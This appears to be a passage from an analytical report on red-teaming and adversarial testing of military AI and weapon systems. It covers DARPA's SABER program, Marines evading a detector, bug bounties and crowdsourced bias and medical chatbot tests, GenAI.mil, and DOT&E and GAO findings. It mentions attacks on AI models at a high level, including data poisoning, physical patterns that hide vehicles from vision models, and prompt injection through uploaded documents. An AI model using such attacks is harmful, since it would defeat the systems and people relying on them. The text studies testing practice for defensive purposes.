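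If the weights are equal and the red team halves the ground vehicle's speed using half the maximum time and cost, it scores 2, so its final target is 2.8. The team could reach that target by making the attack about 43 percent faster and cheaper, without slowing the vehicle further. Doing nothing would score 3, because it takes no time and costs nothing.

Different weights can solve this problem. With 80 percent of the weight on performance and the rest split evenly, doing nothing scores only 1.25, while the original attack still scores 2. DARPA left the weights and scaling open to suit each exercise. Judging how vulnerable the vehicle is requires the figure for P as well as the combined score. Bastian's slides also present the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational risk, but the inverse falls as attacks become more damaging, so a low value would mean high risk.

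#### Awards and progress

SABER started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect it to start in early November 2025, but the award notice for BAE Systems, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), gives a date of 1 February 2026. That contract is worth $3.9 million, and Lockheed Martin received one for $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

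If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first experiment on the ground vehicle was due in June and the third in November, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. If the schedule instead began with Kitware's award, each date would be about three months later. There appears to be no public account of a completed experiment or its results. The experiments require secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication, so the lack of public results doesn't mean the program has failed or stalled.

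The results should eventually reach people who test weapons. The intended users include the operational test office and US Cyber Command, and SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* also names the National Security Agency as a partner. For now, a program office can borrow SABER's test design but has no public success rates to use in a threat analysis.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

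The best-known story of troops fooling a military AI system comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre attributed it to Phil Root, a DARPA official who had managed Squad X, a program that gave infantry squads AI and robots.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root's account from the book. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor to help train it to recognize people. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid giggling under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The article doesn't explain how the other three got through.

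Retellings have changed some of the details. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives a week of training and a distance of 300 yards. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* relied on a photographed page of the book and described Root as an unknown source named "Phil." The main events are the same in each version, but the versions don't corroborate one another because they all rely on Root's recollection. DARPA reported a Squad X field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, in July 2019, but it's unclear whether the challenge took place there. No test report on the challenge seems to be public.

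The story is therefore an anecdote, though from a well-placed witness. Two pairs of Marines moved together, so there were at most six separate approaches. Even if all six were independent, a sensor that detected 39 percent of such approaches would have a 5 percent chance of missing all six. Root also gave no figure for how often the sensor detected Marines who walked up normally that day, which a tester would need to measure the effect of the disguises.

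The Marines who took up the challenge had an advantage if they had also supplied the training data, because they would have known exactly which movements the model had seen. They were at a disadvantage in having no copy of the model and only improvised equipment. A human sentry beside the sensor would probably have heard them giggling. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about the systems of 2026.

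Root described another Squad X experiment in SIGNAL Media's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*. AI mounted on drones tried to identify Marines in several environments and in different camouflage uniforms. Some of the uniforms worked well. The article gives no number of flights or detection rates, and Root was mainly interested in the training data the experiment produced. Still, the two accounts suggest that troops can sometimes evade a detector with ordinary fieldcraft and no knowledge of machine learning.

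### Robotic vehicles under attack

The most relevant allied trial was Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States ran under AUKUS, their defense technology partnership. It took place at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023. Janes (2024) reported that Britain sent two Viking unmanned ground vehicles and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with autonomy software that the US Army developed.

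Australian defense scientists played the attacker, according to InnovationAus. They used electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with positioning and timing signals such as GPS. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) describes the purpose as finding and fixing weaknesses and learning how autonomous vehicles behave under attack. The trial had some independence because the attackers had not built the vehicles, which two other countries supplied.

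The three governments don't appear to have published how often the vehicles failed or under which attack, so TORVICE shows that allies can stage such a test but not how vulnerable the vehicles were. It is also unclear how much of the trial concerned AI. A vehicle that gets lost without GPS may have a navigation problem that any robot would share, while one that drives into a ditch because a laser has distorted its view of the ground has a perception problem.

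Ordinary exercises with an opposing force provide less evidence about whether a system can resist deception than their realism suggests. Overland AI, a maker of autonomous ground vehicles, sent four of them to an Army exercise with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division. According to the company's account, published by ASDNews as *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026), the vehicles cut resupply times by about half, and one mission took supplies 8 kilometers to a sniper team while the opposing force was active in the area. These results concern the vehicles' usefulness, but an acquisition official would also need to know whether the vehicles resisted the opposing force's attempts at deception or never faced any.

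### What a week in the field can settle

Unlike laboratory tests, field exercises can show whether attackers manage to put a pattern where the drone will see it, how long that takes, and whether the crew notices something odd. They can also show that some failures are harmless. For example, a model might miss a truck in half the images but still detect it in time because the drone circles the area twice.

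The greatest weakness of field exercises is the small number of runs. If a drone normally completes 80 percent of its missions, testers would need about 80 flights with an attack and 80 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. In a seven-day experiment, that means about 23 flights a day to test one attack at one level of access. SABER's ground exercise may need fewer runs, because average speed gives more information per run than success or failure does. But a commander may find it harder to judge how much a slower vehicle matters.

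Safety rules prevent testers from observing some of the most important outcomes. Testers can't let an armed drone choose a real person as a target, and a safety operator will normally stop a heavy vehicle before it hits anything. Testers have to specify in the test plan how they will score a run that someone stopped. If they discard those runs, they will lose the worst failures, but if they count every one as a successful attack, a nervous operator could make the system look worse than it is.

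The red team's skill affects every result, and SABER's design makes that effect hard to separate from the effect of the tools. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new techniques and tools will assess AI systems more effectively than a team without them. The plan compares an early experiment using existing tools with later ones using new tools. By the ninth month, the red team will also have had months to study the same vehicle, so a higher score could come from the tools or from practice. DARPA could separate the two by bringing in, for the last experiment, a second team with equal experience of the vehicle but only the old tools.

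It will also be difficult to apply the findings to other weapons. Bastian chose a ground vehicle and a drone because they differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement, and he expects that methods that work on both should work on new systems. That is plausible for the methods, but because the two systems differ in all these ways at once, the exercises alone won't show why an attack works on the vehicle and fails on the drone. Testers could look for the reason in a laboratory or simulator, then use the next week in the field to test the explanation that looks most likely.

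## Bug bounties and crowdsourced tests

In a bug bounty, a system's owner invites strangers to look for faults and pays for the ones it can confirm. Hundreds of people can take part, but they can usually attack only a small part of the system, such as a website or a chat window. A field exercise instead gives one skilled team a few days with a complete system.

### How a bounty works

The Defense Department's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. In a bounty, the system's owner first sets the scope and then gives participants legal permission to test. The department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists five public websites as the scope. Because breaking into a government computer is normally a crime, the department gave participants legal consent to use specific techniques on those sites.

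The owner also decides who may take part. The department accepted 1,410 vetted hackers, and only 252 of them sent in a report, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*.

Validation is the most laborious step. The hackers submitted 1,189 reports, and the department judged 138 (12 percent) valid and unique. The contractor HackerOne filtered out the rest, including duplicates. Lisa Wiswell, who worked on the program, told FCW (2016) that filtering the reports in-house would have created more work than it saved.

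HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* reports that payments ranged from $100 to $15,000 and totaled about $75,000. That is roughly $540 per confirmed flaw. U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* describes how the department's digital team worked with its existing vendors to repair the flaws in near real time. A little over a month after the pilot, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said they had fixed every flaw, in remarks the Belfer Center published as *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*.

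The whole pilot cost $150,000. Carter said hiring an outside firm for an audit would have cost more than $1 million, according to *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016). His comparison covers price but not thoroughness. A buyer can require a hired auditor to list everything it examined, including the parts where it found nothing. Bounty hunters earn money only for faults, so they have little reason to record a search that failed. A buyer who receives no reports about a component therefore can't tell whether it is sound or nobody tested it.

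The department also planned to add incentives to its acquisition policies for contractors to open their own systems, especially source code written for the department, to this kind of testing. That would be more useful to a weapons buyer than another test of public websites.

Later bounties lasted longer. CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023) announced a year-long program in which invited researchers could test some of the AI office's public websites at any time. A standing bounty would suit AI well, because a model that withstood attack may be replaced by a different one within months.

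### From software flaws to biased answers

A website flaw is fairly easy to confirm, because a second person can repeat the steps and see whether they work. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and two judges may disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

CDAO encountered both problems in its first bounty for AI behavior, which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran the contest on an open-source chatbot. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the contest offered $24,000 in prizes and used a legal definition of bias, under which the model's output had to disproportionately affect a federally protected class. The companies would divide the money using a scoring rubric.

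The winner described the contest in SecuringDev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, where most of the money went to the top three. Participants had to invent plausible military uses for the model, such as choosing candidates for officer training, and show that its answers favored or disfavored a protected group.

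By this account, the judges had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear test of what counted as bias. They dismissed some findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely." They rejected others that the contractor had already reproduced, without explaining why. ConductorAI also changed some rules between the two rounds. This is one participant's account, but that participant won, submitted 150 findings, and praised the organizers for attempting something new. If the account is accurate, the number of findings counted as valid depended partly on who judged a report and when it arrived.

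The account also shows how easily a tester can misread a repeated result. Ten times in a row, the model picked the same three people from a list of five. The winner put the odds of this at less than 0.06 percent if the choices were random, but they are actually about one in a billion. However, a model set to give its most likely answer will repeat itself even when it chooses on merit. To demonstrate bias, a tester has to swap the candidates' names or sexes, keep their qualifications the same, and see whether the choice changes. The winner correctly varied one factor at a time but gives no figures from those comparisons.

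#### What Congress asked for

By then, Congress had passed its own provision on AI bounties, Section 1542 of the fiscal 2024 defense act (U.S. Congress, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2023). It required CDAO to develop a bounty program within 180 days, if funds were available, for broadly trained generative models entering military use. It also required the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "as may be appropriate," that contracts allow for participation in the program.

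The law required CDAO to develop a bounty program, but the word "may" makes carrying it out optional. The department can therefore put a model into service without running a bounty on it. DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program, prize competition* reported that CDAO had already asked industry for a "bias bounty" in July 2023, so the 2024 contest wasn't simply a response to the law.

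### The military-medicine pilot

CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program is its most substantial public attempt to test language models with a crowd. The official announcement of 2 January 2025, which OrangeSlices AI reposted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions two exercises, one of which offered a financial bounty in spring 2024. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* identifies that exercise as the bias bounty, but the first bias contest ended in February and CDAO had promised a second, so the announcement may refer to either. The announcement gives no results.

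The other exercise, held in fall 2024, concerned military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's health-record systems. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The announcement reports "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases."

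A department spokesperson described the design in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'*. Volunteers from the Military Health System were told to simulate real situations, such as summarizing a patient's record, using fictional cases. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias, and internal and external reviewers examined the plan beforehand. The spokesperson said some findings involved demographic bias but gave few other details.

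Using fictional cases protected patients, and hiding the models' names stopped participants from favoring a brand they knew. But the department also declined to identify the models once the exercise was over, when their names could no longer influence anyone's judgment. As a result, a hospital choosing a product can't use the results to compare suppliers.

No technical report on the pilot appears to be public. The announcement doesn't define a finding, identify who checked the findings, or explain how they were scored. The reviews the spokesperson mentioned covered the plan, so they don't supply these details. The organizers may have had a careful scoring system and never published it.

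### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

Press coverage made the figure sound firmer than it was. Perez's MeriTalk article first reported that the pilot had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities, but later quoted the official wording, "potential vulnerabilities and biases."

The failure rate can't be calculated because the department hasn't published the number of conversations. If each of 200 participants had 20 conversations, 800 findings would be 20 for every 100 conversations. If each had 200, the figure would be 2. The total also combines three models and two uses, so it could hide large differences between them. The invented figures below add up to 800.

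| Model | Findings | Conversations | Findings per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10,000 | 4 |
| B | 250 | 5,000 | 5 |
| C | 150 | 1,000 | 15 |

Model C has the fewest findings but the worst rate. A buyer who looked only at the first column would choose it.

The medical pilot's total of 800 findings may also include duplicates. In Hack the Pentagon, 88 percent of the reports were invalid or duplicates. If the 800 were unsorted reports and shrank by the same proportion, about 93 would be left. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing whether anyone had sorted the findings.

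Organizers should still record duplicates, because the overlap helps them estimate how many faults nobody has found. Suppose one group finds 60 distinct faults, a second group working separately finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. The groups have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes all faults are equally easy to find, but both groups will tend to find the obvious ones.

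Findings also differ in severity. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while one that describes a patient rudely probably won't, yet each could count as one finding.

Even a complete count wouldn't predict how often the models fail in a clinic. The volunteers simulated real situations, but people in a red-team exercise also try to provoke failures. To measure a failure rate, testers would need questions that represent ordinary use. They would ask every model each question several times, then have clinicians count the dangerous answers without knowing which model wrote them.

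CDAO planned to turn the pilot's results into benchmark datasets, fixed sets of test material for evaluating future vendors. These would let later testers calculate failure rates and could bring the pilot's results into purchasing decisions. But a benchmark made from the faults of three models in 2024 would mostly test for old faults. In late 2025, the Defense Health Agency made a limited release of a closely related product, an AI agent that records and analyzes conversations between doctors and patients, according to a notice accompanying the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). It isn't publicly clear whether the agency used the pilot's data to test the agent.

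### Crowds and expert teams

Of the two CDAO exercises, the bias bounty drew members of the public, while the medical pilot relied on people who do the work the models would assist with. The two crowds compare with an expert red team roughly as follows.

| | Public crowd | Military volunteers | Expert red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many people and methods, often drawn to the same easy faults | Many realistic questions from likely users | Fewer people, who can pursue one attack for weeks |
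| Domain knowledge | Uneven | Strong on the job, often weak on attacking models | Strong on attacks, needs help judging their consequences |
| Access | Usually a website or chat window | Usually a chat window | Can include the model's parameters, data and network |
| Secrecy | Unclassified material only | Depends on clearances | Can use classified intelligence |

The best reason to recruit users as testers is their domain knowledge. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where people with clinical and computing expertise looked for realistic medical prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. The paper argues that clinicians can recognize vulnerabilities that a model's developers may miss. For example, a nurse might notice a dangerous dose in a summary that reads well to a computer scientist. The workshop also defined a vulnerability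 by its possible clinical harm, which is more precise than anything the department has published about its own pilot.

Crowds can find serious attacks as well as simple mistakes, as Nasr and colleagues' competition showed, but its human participants knew they were trying to defeat a defense. Doctors simulating a normal day at work would be less likely to hide malicious instructions in a patient's record, so the medical pilot may have revealed little about deliberate attacks.

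Secrecy limits what a military can share with crowdsourced testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department should do its own red-teaming because it has mission knowledge and classified threat models that outside vendors are unlikely to reproduce. The same argument applies to testers recruited from the public.

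For the reconnaissance drone, the army could let a large group of soldiers attack the ground station's language model with invented reports. A cleared red team could then try the soldiers' best ideas on the complete system. Giving the vision model to the public would be unwise, because a participant could keep a copy and look for patterns that hide trucks from it.

### Testing generative AI for the whole department

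The department now offers generative AI to more than 3 million people. Manual 5000.101 excludes this technology, so the public record of its testing consists mainly of security approvals and press reports.

The Air Force Research Laboratory released an early chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* says the chatbot's authority to operate is based on standard government security controls. The Army still blocked it from Army networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The block shows that one service can refuse another's security approval, but not that a red team had broken the chatbot.

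GenAI.mil replaced NIPRGPT in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War described GenAI.mil's tools as certified for controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A model running in a well-protected environment could still be open to prompt injection through an uploaded document.

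#### Who attacked it, and when

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT after "months of security testing." In the version published by Nextgov (2026), a former defense official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

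This account is the clearest public evidence that the government did adversarial testing on the platform before release, but it comes from one unnamed former official. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) repeats the account but credits the same interview. Neither agency appears to have published what it tried, how often it succeeded, or whether it tested the models' answers as well as the systems around them.

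Suppliers such as OpenAI and Google run their own red-team exercises on their commercial models and choose which results to publish. The military versions differ in their settings, data and connections, so an attack that fails on a commercial chatbot might work on the military one. The Federation of American Scientists' memo described the department's evaluations of AI as vendor-led or ad hoc. It cited a pilot with the contractor Scale AI, begun in February 2024, as a first step toward better evaluations.

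GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, and officials don't intend its models for combat, but mistakes could still affect military planning. Military Times reported that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An enemy who influenced the documents such a team uploads might be able to influence the plan.

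#### Whether tests affected a purchase

There is no public evidence that a failed adversarial test stopped the department from buying a generative model. Testing may have delayed one. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product in February. By June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*, the company expected to launch it in early July, pending certification. It launched almost two months later than that. A security flaw could explain the delay, but so could paperwork or preparing the platform for two new products.

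A bad test result would also have come too late to help the department choose between suppliers. Officials had signed an agreement for xAI's model around December 2025, and OpenAI had announced its participation more than six months before launch. A bad result could still have postponed a release or forced a repair.

The one well-documented exclusion resulted from a dispute over permitted uses, so it isn't evidence of how the model performed under attack. The department had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the department demanded access for any lawful purpose. Vincent reported that the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was "illegal and baseless."

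The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes moving these tests before the contract award and having CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell do the red-teaming. The timing is right, because a buyer has the most leverage before signing. The choice of testers is more doubtful, because the cell's staff would be judging products they are supposed to deliver. CDAO created the cell in December 2024 to speed up the delivery of AI.

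CDAO may also lack the staff to organize more crowdsourced tests. Its Responsible AI Division, which led the bias bounties, had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which summarized an October report by the Government Accountability Office. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. After the medical pilot, CDAO promised a playbook to help other parts of the department run such exercises themselves. That could spread the work if those organizations have people who can check and score the crowd's findings.

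## How often and how late systems are attacked in tests

A red team can influence a purchase only if it attacks the system before officials commit to buying it. The fullest public record of American operational testing is the annual report by DOT&E, the operational test office, on the programs it oversees. In March 2026, DOT&E published the edition for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Its totals cover operational and live-fire tests of every kind and don't separate out the tests that involved a red team or the systems that contain AI, so the histories of individual programs are a better guide to timing.

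### The fiscal 2025 totals

The oversight list held 173 systems at the end of the year. A program can qualify because of its cost, because Congress or the department has a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability. The army's reconnaissance drone might qualify for the last reason, but a cheaper drone with an off-the-shelf vision model might not qualify.

During the year, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of systems. In an evaluation, it can judge whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective (able to carry out its missions), suitable (reliable, safe and usable enough for service) and survivable (able to withstand enemy threats, including cyber attack).

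| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing adequate | 16 of 26 (62%) | Similar, according to DOT&E |
| System effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| System suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| System survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the other 10 evaluations that judged the testing, six rated it partly adequate and four rated it inadequate. Several of the problems DOT&E lists would weaken an adversarial test. Some systems reached troops before operational testing, and some networks and subsystems were off limits to the cyber testers. Some test articles also differed from the equipment being fielded. For an AI system, that could mean testers attacked a model the supplier had since replaced.

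Testing may be judged adequate even when the simulated enemy is fairly weak. The EA-37B, an aircraft that jams enemy communications and radar, completed its initial operational test in July 2025. Most of the testing used less advanced threats because the department's simulations, laboratories and ranges could not represent the most advanced ones. DOT&E still judged the testing adequate to assess the aircraft "at a baseline level."

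Of the four judgments, survivability is the most relevant to adversarial testing. Six of the 12 systems fell short on it, four completely and two partly, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber attack.

#### Why the survivability figures don't show a trend

Six of 12 systems were rated survivable in fiscal 2025, compared with 30 percent over the previous nine years, but chance could explain the difference. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of being rated survivable, six or more of the 12 would be about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2025 share runs from about 21 to 79 percent, which includes the earlier figure. The shares rated effective and suitable were lower than before, so the three ratings show no consistent trend.

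That calculation also treats the 12 systems as a random sample, but they are just the ones that received a survivability rating that year, about 7 percent of the oversight list. In 10 of the 28 evaluations, early fielding and early tests had produced too little data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. A program that fields early may therefore be missing from the survivability figures. If such programs are less secure than others, 50 percent is too high, but the published totals don't show whether they are.

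The ratings also apply to attackers of different capability. In 2021, DOT&E rated two parts of the department's system for issuing digital credentials against moderately capable attackers, one as survivable and the other as not survivable. The part that passed might still fail against a more capable state attacker.

These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate for AI either, because DOT&E's totals don't show how many of the 12 systems contained a trained model or whether anyone attacked one. A system could earn a good rating because its armor and networks held up, even if a painted pattern would have made it misread its camera images.

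### When red teams reached particular systems

The published accounts of the programs below don't describe attacks on AI models, but they are relevant because AI programs depend on the same test agencies, red teams and schedules.

| System | Production or use | Adversarial cyber testing |
|---|---|---|
| KC-46A tanker | Approved for global combat operations in 2022 | Cyber part of operational testing finished in fiscal 2025 |
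| F-15EX fighter | Full-rate production decision in June 2024 | Planned for the last quarter of 2025 |
| MH-139A helicopter | Full-rate decision planned for January 2026 | Normally around the initial operational test, which came before the decision |
| Battlefield medical software | Most applications due for fielding from fiscal 2026 | June 2025 |
| Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture | Components already in use | No operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2025 |

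#### The tanker

Operational testing of the KC-46A aerial refueling tanker began in May 2019, according to DOT&E. Testers started a third and final phase of cooperative cyber testing in September 2023, and DOT&E reported plans for a second phase of adversarial assessment in fiscal 2024. The cyber part of operational testing ended in fiscal 2025, more than five years after operational testing began.

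McConnell Air Force Base's *KC-46A IOT&E reaches new milestone* describes a two-part cyber assessment held there in September and December 2023, which took the program office, Air Mobility Command, several cyber test organizations and the base a year to coordinate. A program that starts arranging such a test only when its aircraft are ready could wait a year for the first attack.

The Air Force was already using the tanker. Grosswald's *KC-46A Tanker Readiness Falls as USAF Fixes Drag On* reports that its first full-scale operational deployment began in October 2024 and that Boeing had delivered 89 of the 168 aircraft on contract. The article is undated but describes a test in early 2025 as still to come, so the count probably dates from around the end of 2024. If so, the Air Force had received more than half of the aircraft by about the time the cyber tests finished. Repairing a serious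 flaw found in the last assessment could have meant modifying dozens of them.

The plan for a second adversarial phase implies that a red team had already attacked the tanker once, and that earlier phase may have exposed the worst faults. The operational test as a whole stayed open for reasons other than cyber testing. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in March that the tanker was still in restricted service because its camera system and part of its refueling boom had not passed their tests.

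#### The fighter and the helicopter

The Defense Department approved full-rate production of the F-15EX fighter in June 2024, before the aircraft's cyber tests. The first operational unit received its first aircraft that month. DOT&E's November 2023 report on the initial operational test had stated that testers still needed to do cyber testing on a production-representative aircraft. The Air Force moved the cyber tests from second-lot to third-lot production aircraft. According to DOT&E, the Air Force completed a cooperative assessment in fiscal 2025 and planned the adversarial assessment for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, at least 16 months after the production decision.

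The law requires a DOT&E report before full-rate production, but the F-15EX case suggests that the report can meet this requirement even if it lists a cyber test as missing. A buyer who wants the cyber test done first would need to make it a condition of the production decision.

The MH-139A, a military version of a commercial helicopter, followed a more conventional order. DOT&E's *MH-139A Grey Wolf* records that government-led developmental testing ended in February 2024 and that the initial operational test was due to start in early 2025. Montalbano (2025) reported in *MH-139 full-rate production decision now planned for January* that the test started late and that the Air Force therefore postponed the full-rate decision from September to November 2025, and later to January 2026. Because the Air Force held the decision until after the test, the results of an adversarial assessment held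 at the usual point would have been available in time. The schedule alone doesn't show how thorough the attacks were. By the full-rate decision, an aircraft program will normally have ordered some aircraft at a lower rate.

#### Software that keeps changing

The department's Joint Operational Medicine Information Systems program supplies applications that medical staff use to record care in the field. According to DOT&E, testers ran a cooperative assessment in April 2025 and an adversarial one in June, and the program planned to start fielding most of the applications in fiscal 2026. One application, which shows commanders the state of medical units and supplies, had already reached most combatant commands. Its operational test in fiscal 2024 was not meant to assess cyber survivability.

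The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, US Cyber Command's planned network of systems for cyber operations, is a harder case because it has no single fielding date and its components change on separate schedules. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that the whole architecture had no operational test in fiscal 2024 or 2025. There was too little data to judge whether the architecture could continue its missions under cyber attack.

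Testers examined some of the parts. They ran several cyber resilience tests on the platform cyber forces use to coordinate and carry out operations, and regular operational tests on the training environment. But the services' test agencies could not keep up with the constant software changes, and DOT&E concluded that the services were still fielding capabilities without enough testing. DOT&E wanted a regular cycle of dedicated operational tests to begin in fiscal 2026.

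Missile defense has the same problem on a larger scale. An earlier DOT&E report had named cyber attack as one of the system's five main challenges. In fiscal 2025, red teams attacked individual parts of the system, including a transportable radar, but nobody had rigorously tested the combined system against cyber attack in realistic conditions. The Missile Defense Agency had struggled to hold such tests on the planned scale because other tests ran late, some components were unavailable, and the agency decided that other components could not be tested as currently configured. Meanwhile, parts of the system were helping to defend Israel against Iranian missiles.

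Scheduling conflicts can also prevent a test. The Air Force canceled a cooperative assessment on an F-22 fighter with new software, planned for April 2025, for this reason. Testers did investigate the software's cyber weaknesses in a St. Louis laboratory in May.

These cases show that a single program can pass one kind of adversarial test before a decision and another kind long afterwards. A statement that a weapon "underwent cyber testing before fielding" is therefore of limited use unless it also identifies the test and the version tested. The cases can't be used to estimate an average delay, because they aren't a random sample and the public entries record different dates.

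### What auditors found in 2018 and 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that operational testers had routinely found cyber weaknesses that threatened the missions of systems under development. Testers used fairly simple tools to take control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Some program officials dismissed the results as unrealistic.

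GAO also warned in 2018 that the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, because some programs had not been tested and the tests did not represent every kind of threat. The audit covered tests from 2012 to 2017, before the current manuals, so it does not show how easily a red team could break into today's weapons. Its warning about untested programs still applies to any list of known faults.

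#### The June 2026 audit

GAO's later audit concerned the operational test office, which oversees testing. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes him as saying these functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency." He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

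GAO auditors worked on *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from January to June of that year. They compared staffing data from before and after the order, reviewed documents, and interviewed officials in the test office and elsewhere in the department. They also examined records from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research center that supports the office and manages its test data. These methods suit an audit of the office's capacity, but they do not measure whether weapons have become easier to attack.

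GAO's appendix gives the number of authorized civilian positions in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
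| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table's first column may leave out units that the reorganization abolished. The May figures in the appendix add up to 89, but Breaking Defense reports that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) identifies two abolished units, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. By either count, the office lost about half its positions or more, even after the partial recovery.

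The cuts fell unevenly. By January 2026, the Cyber Assessment Program, which pays for red teams in exercises, had recovered nearly all its positions, while the office's land warfare section had recovered one of the 15 it lost. If the army's drone came under land warfare, its program might find a cyber specialist more easily than someone who could judge whether the opposing force had used realistic camouflage.

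Action officers, who assess individual programs, told auditors they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They believed weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops. GAO also reported that a halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that officers had less secure workspace for handling classified information.

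#### Programs outside the list

The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 for four years. Some programs had finished testing, ended or merged with others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore doesn't measure how many weapons missed red-team testing they should have had.

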